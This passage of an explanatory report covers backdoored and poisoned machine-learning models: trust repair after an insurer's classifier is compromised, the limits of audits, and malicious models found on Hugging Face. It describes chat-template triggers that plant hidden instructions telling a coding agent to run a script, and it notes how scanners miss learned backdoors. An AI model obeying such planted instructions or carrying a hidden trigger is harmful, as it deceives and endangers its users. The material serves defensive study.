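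In Kim and colleagues' second experiment, 444 students read the accountant's reply and then read that an independent audit of her files by the state accountancy board had found either evidence of wrongdoing or none. The table again shows how likely they were to hire her.

| Accusation and audit result | She had apologised | She had denied it |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing the rules, cleared | 5.20 | 5.31 |
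| Acting deliberately, cleared | 4.38 | 5.67 |
| Not knowing the rules, found guilty | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Acting deliberately, found guilty | 4.07 | 2.82 |

After an audit cleared an accountant who had denied the accusation, participants rated her at least as highly as pilot participants had before anyone accused her. This comparison is rough because the two groups were different people. A denial alone had repaired only part of the damage.

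**Independent audit.** An auditor can't clear a classifier so convincingly, because existing tests miss some backdoors. Suppose the insurer believes there is a 50% chance that its repaired classifier still has one. It hires an auditor whose scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and correctly clears 90% of clean ones. If the scanner finds nothing, the chance of a backdoor is still

*(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 10%*

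If the attacker used a backdoor that the scanner can't distinguish from a clean model, the result tells the insurer nothing.

An auditor can be more certain about what people did than about the model. Emails and access logs may show when the insurer learned of the backdoor, who could change the model and whether managers ignored a warning. These findings can restore confidence in the insurer's honesty and care, even if some doubt about the model remains.

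In the second experiment, participants were less willing to hire the accountant if the audit contradicted what she had said. The insurer should be careful about denying that an employee was involved before it knows whether one was. Apologising for something that turns out not to have happened can also do harm, as the rating of 4.38 shows. It seems safer for the insurer to announce what it has established and what it is still investigating, although Kim and colleagues didn't test a reply like that.

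Some evidence suggests that these findings apply to organisations as well as individuals. *An Empirical Examination of Organisational Trust Recovery* compared six ways for organisations to win back customers after failures of competence and integrity, and found that apology and denial were the most effective. Both improved satisfaction and loyalty by making the organisation seem more trustworthy.

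Customers may also care about who will supervise the system in future. Srinivasan and Abi told 368 people about a fault in Fiat Chrysler cars. When an algorithm had caused the fault, people rated the company higher if it promised more technological supervision (4.71) than if it promised more supervision by managers (4.13). When employees had caused it, people rated the company higher if it promised more supervision by managers (4.63) than more technological supervision (4.15). The insurer's customers might therefore welcome more human checks if they see the backdoor as the work of a dishonest person, but not if they see it as a computer fault. The insurer should choose the checks that work best, even if customers would prefer others.

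Replacing the classifier with one from a different supplier, trained on different data, breaks the connection with whoever planted the backdoor. The insurer can explain this to customers more easily than a repair that may have removed the backdoor. But the old false records remain, and the insurer can't prove that the new classifier has no backdoor either.

If the insurer keeps a limit on automatic payments, it does not need to trust the new classifier as much. An auditor can test a $200 limit by submitting a claim for $201.

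## What has been found outside the laboratory

Researchers planted nearly all the backdoors described so far to study them. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues wrote in their final report on TrojAI that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild", though they warned against taking this as a guarantee of safety. Ten months later, a scan of public models found some that responded to a secret phrase. The rule for responding to the phrase was in a short text program stored alongside the weights, so the models hadn't learned it in training.

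To confirm that a classifier in use has a planted backdoor, an investigator has to find a trigger that reliably produces the target label and then show that someone put it there on purpose, because a natural trojan can behave the same way.

### TrojAI's search of public models

Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI's detection methods, run on models from public repositories, found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed AI systems. This finding doesn't rule out a single backdoored model with few users, and the detectors often did poorly on unfamiliar models.

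Detectors could miss backdoors that work only some of the time. Four teams' detectors had perfect scores on a set of language models whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. When testers tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. Scores for detectors for question-answering models fell much less, typically by less than 0.05 AUC.

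Reese and colleagues report that the security company Wiz found flaws in AI services run by SAP and by Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models. An intruder could have used such flaws to alter other customers' models. In another demonstration, called PoisonGPT, researchers offered a tampered model under a name that resembled a trusted one. According to Reese and colleagues, most publicly known cases are demonstrations like these or fairly simple attempts at poisoning.

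### Where an attack can hide in a model file

Criminals use model files to attack people, mostly by putting malicious code in them. This code runs on the victim's computer and need not affect the model's answers. A learned backdoor changes the model's answers without running any extra program.

| | Learned backdoor | Altered chat template | Malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | The weights | A text program stored with the weights | Instructions inside the file |
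| What sets it off | A trigger in the input | Any message, or a trigger phrase | Usually loading or running the model |
| Direct effect | A false output | Hidden instructions to the model | The attacker's program runs |
| How to look for it | Test the model or analyse its weights | Read the template | Scan the file or watch what it does |

A chat template turns a conversation into the exact text that a language model reads. Image and malware classifiers don't normally have one.

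### The scan of November 2026

In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious models from two attackers, with 2,428 downloads in total. The number of victims is probably lower than the title suggests, because one person can download a model several times and some people never run what they download.

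All five models were in GGUF, a format for running language models on one's own computer. One attacker had written a trigger phrase into the chat template. When a user's message contained the phrase, the template added a fake system instruction, hidden from the user, for a coding agent to download and run a script.

For the victim, this is much like using one of the backdoored coding agents that researchers have built. The difference matters more to an investigator, because anyone who opens the template can read the trigger and the instruction, and replacing the template removes both. A learned backdoor is hard to find or remove.

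The other attacker, known as Mir2k, hid a Windows remote-access program after the weights, in a part of the file that model-loading software ignores. Such a program lets an outsider control the computer. The hidden program did nothing until the attacker rewrote the templates on the day of the scan. The new templates were meant to make the models begin every answer with a command that would unpack and start the program if the user ran it. This attack had no trigger phrase and relied on users trusting the model enough to run the command.

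Düzgün's tool scans for altered templates and hidden data but doesn't test what a model has learned. It can also rebuild an infected file without the malicious parts, but it leaves the weights unchanged. The scan would therefore miss a learned backdoor, and the rebuilt file would still contain it.

The search was also narrower than the figure of 3.27 million suggests. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* counted 156,838 GGUF models on Hugging Face in January 2026, about 5% of the number of repositories in the November scan. Five malicious models would be about one in 31,000 GGUF models, compared with one in 650,000 of all repositories.

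Hugging Face runs security checks on uploads, but they can miss a backdoor in a chat template. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) reports that several models with poisoned templates were uploaded to the site, and that a completed scan of one raised no warnings. The checks look for malware and unsafe code, whereas a template is plain text that the site treats as ordinary settings.

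### Code that runs when a model loads

Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that can run commands while the file loads. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes files on Hugging Face that downloaded and started remote-access programs this way.

In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) looked for such files by running models in isolation and recording their requests to the operating system, such as requests to open a file or connect to another computer. They tested 145,000 models uploaded to three websites between 25 March and 5 May 2026. Forty-one were malicious, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face. By 19 August they had tested another 224,164 models from Hugging Face and found 105 more malicious ones.

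Ali and Case describe only two models from each period as real-world malware. Many of the others may be tests or demonstrations. They also examined an older collection of 84 supposedly malicious models, of which 16 did nothing worse than print a message.

One of the real attacks didn't include a working model. The page described a language model that would need about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was only 10 kilobytes. Loading the file gave the attacker control of the computer. People had downloaded it 108 times in three days before Ali and Case found it. Another file collected information about the computer and sent it out. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) noted that the site had flagged this file as unsafe but still let people download it.

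Ali and Case acknowledge that their method can miss code that waits for a particular input, because they run each model on made-up data such as a random image. Even if they ran a backdoored classifier on the input that triggers it, a record of its requests to the operating system couldn't show that its label was false, because it makes the same requests whether it labels a roof "storm damage" or "wear and tear".

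Attackers can also reach many people without tampering with a model. Hive Security reports that a copy of an OpenAI model page appeared on Hugging Face on 7 May 2026, with an added program that stole information from Windows computers. It was the site's top trending model within 18 hours and had over 244,000 recorded downloads. The number of people who ran the program is unknown. The Hacker News (2026) linked the attack to a server that criminals had already used to spread malware through a software package.

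### Flagged models in use

A dangerous model can stay in use after a scanner has flagged it. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public code for the names of 16,977 flagged models on Hugging Face. They found 3,757 of the models, or 22%, in 5,040 software projects. Some of these uses are harmless, since the model that appeared most often is one developers use for automated tests.

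One of the most widely used models the scanner flagged is a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads. Its name appears in 449 projects, and other developers have fine-tuned it into 24 new models. The scanner flagged it because its file could run code while loading, which does not show whether its labels are correct.

The figure of 16,977 models covers more than backdoors, because the database includes unsafe loading and code that runs while the model is working, as well as backdoors built into a model's structure. Some flags are probably false alarms. When Ali and Case ran several scanners on 10,000 models, the scanners flagged 565 between them, but a manual check confirmed only eight as malicious. One of those scanners comes from the company that runs the database. Ali and Case's own method found five of the eight.

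Nguyen, Le and Babar also looked at how developers load flagged models. None of the recurring code patterns they found checked where a model came from or tried to make it safe. Developers who don't check for problems already listed in a public database seem unlikely to look for a learned backdoor, which is much harder to find.

### Gmail and ByteDance

Two real cases come closer to the attacks in the experiments, because attackers reportedly interfered with what a model learned or how it was trained.

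Reese and colleagues describe attempts to get past Gmail's spam classifier by gradually shifting what it classifies as spam. A spammer could do this, for example, by using many accounts to mark spam as legitimate. This is a form of poisoning, but they describe no secret trigger. A backdoor would let through only messages with the trigger, whereas this kind of poisoning, if it works, also lets through other people's spam of the same type, and Google can see the error rate rise in ordinary email.

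In the other case, a ByteDance intern allegedly sabotaged model training. The allegation comes from a Chinese news report that Reuters cited, and Reese and colleagues say little information is available. Someone with that access might have been able to plant a backdoor, but Reese and colleagues mention no trigger. Sabotage can also make training fail or produce a worse model.

The other insider cases listed are alleged thefts of code or trade secrets from Tesla, Google and Yahoo. Stolen code is immediately valuable to a competitor, whereas a backdoor is valuable only if the company deploys the model and the attacker can reach it.

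### What practitioners reported

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning. Asked which attack would affect their organisation most, ten chose poisoning, six model theft and four a backdoored model. These answers show what people feared, not what had happened to them. The published counts add up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations could choose only one attack.

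Most of the organisations were poorly equipped to notice an attack. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. One security analyst was more worried about targeted phishing emails and ordinary malware, and said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". The sample included no start-ups, and most of the organisations were based in the United States or Europe and worked in fields where security is especially important.

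For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but only five described an attack on machine learning itself.

| What the practitioner described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Inputs that fooled a model | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| Another security incident | 4 |
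| Too little detail to tell | 9 |

One of the two replies about poisoning said only that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs, which could describe a backdoor or many other things. The other described employees at a partner company who labelled training data and felt threatened by automation. Some delayed the work or sabotaged the labels, which harmed the models. Sabotaging the labels was deliberate poisoning, but the reply mentioned no trigger.

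Practitioners often found it hard to tell an attack from a fault. Two of the three replies about misleading inputs described self-driving vehicles misreading images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. Another practitioner described a malware model that got worse because its training data contained too much of one malware family. A badly configured filter had caused the excess, though it looked like poisoning.

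People who worried about poisoning most often said it mattered for their particular application. Some feared wrong decisions, financial losses or unfair bias. Those who weren't worried mostly said that outsiders couldn't reach their training data, or doubted that anyone would bother to poison it. The case of the resentful labellers suggests that the first reason is weaker than it seems, because a company may depend on partners who have access to its data.

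The survey can't give a reliable rate of attacks. Grosse and colleagues recruited people through their own contacts and online communities, in English, and up to 35 of the participants may have been academics with no industry experience. Some participants even rated an attack that the researchers had made up as highly relevant. The sample was also too small to find rare events. If 1% of organisations knew that they had a backdoored model, a random sample of 139 would still miss all of them about a quarter of the time, since

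*0.99¹³⁹ ≈ 0.25*

### Why confirmed cases are missing

Attackers may simply have easier methods than backdooring a classifier. A file that runs malware when someone opens it can give an attacker control of a computer within seconds. Planting a backdoor takes more work, and the attacker then has to wait for an organisation to use the model for something valuable. Other attacks can take little effort, as the ten-kilobyte file and the copied OpenAI page show.

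If this is the main reason, a thorough search of models now in use should find very few backdoors. Backdoors should become more common as easier methods of attack stop working, for instance as developers switch to formats such as Safetensors, which store weights but can't run code. The first confirmed cases should involve attackers who want to get past the same classifier many times, since they gain most from a reusable trigger.

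The other possibility is that victims don't notice backdoors or don't report them. In that case, soon after a good detector becomes available, several reports should appear of backdoors that have been in use for years. Some errors that organisations had attributed to bad data should turn out to be attacks. Organisations with the staff to investigate should report more cases than others, even if attackers target them no more often.

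The surveys partly support this explanation. Most of the organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed lacked the tools to secure their models, and nine of the 24 incidents in the later survey were too vague to classify. One person refused to take part in that survey because of confidentiality.

How much the lack of reports proves depends on how likely a backdoor is to come to light. Suppose *m* backdoors are in use and each has a probability *q* that someone finds it and reports it publicly. If the cases are independent, the chance that the public hears of none is

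*(1 − q)ᵐ*

If there were 20 backdoors and each had a 50% chance of becoming public, the probability that none would become public would be about one in a million. If each had only a 5% chance, that probability would be 36%.

For malicious code in public files, *q* is fairly high because websites and security companies constantly scan for it. For learned backdoors, *q* is probably much lower, so the large number of malicious files on record partly reflects where people have looked. TrojAI's search is more informative because it used detectors built for learned backdoors. The search provides some evidence against widespread attacks through popular public models, but it doesn't cover models that companies train privately or buy from a supplier.

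Easier methods seem the better explanation for the lack of cases involving ordinary criminals, who want quick returns and can already get them from malicious files. The lack of cases is much weaker evidence that spy agencies, or insiders who want lasting access to one organisation, are not using backdoors. They might use the trigger only a few times a year, and an organisation that found the backdoor might well keep it secret.
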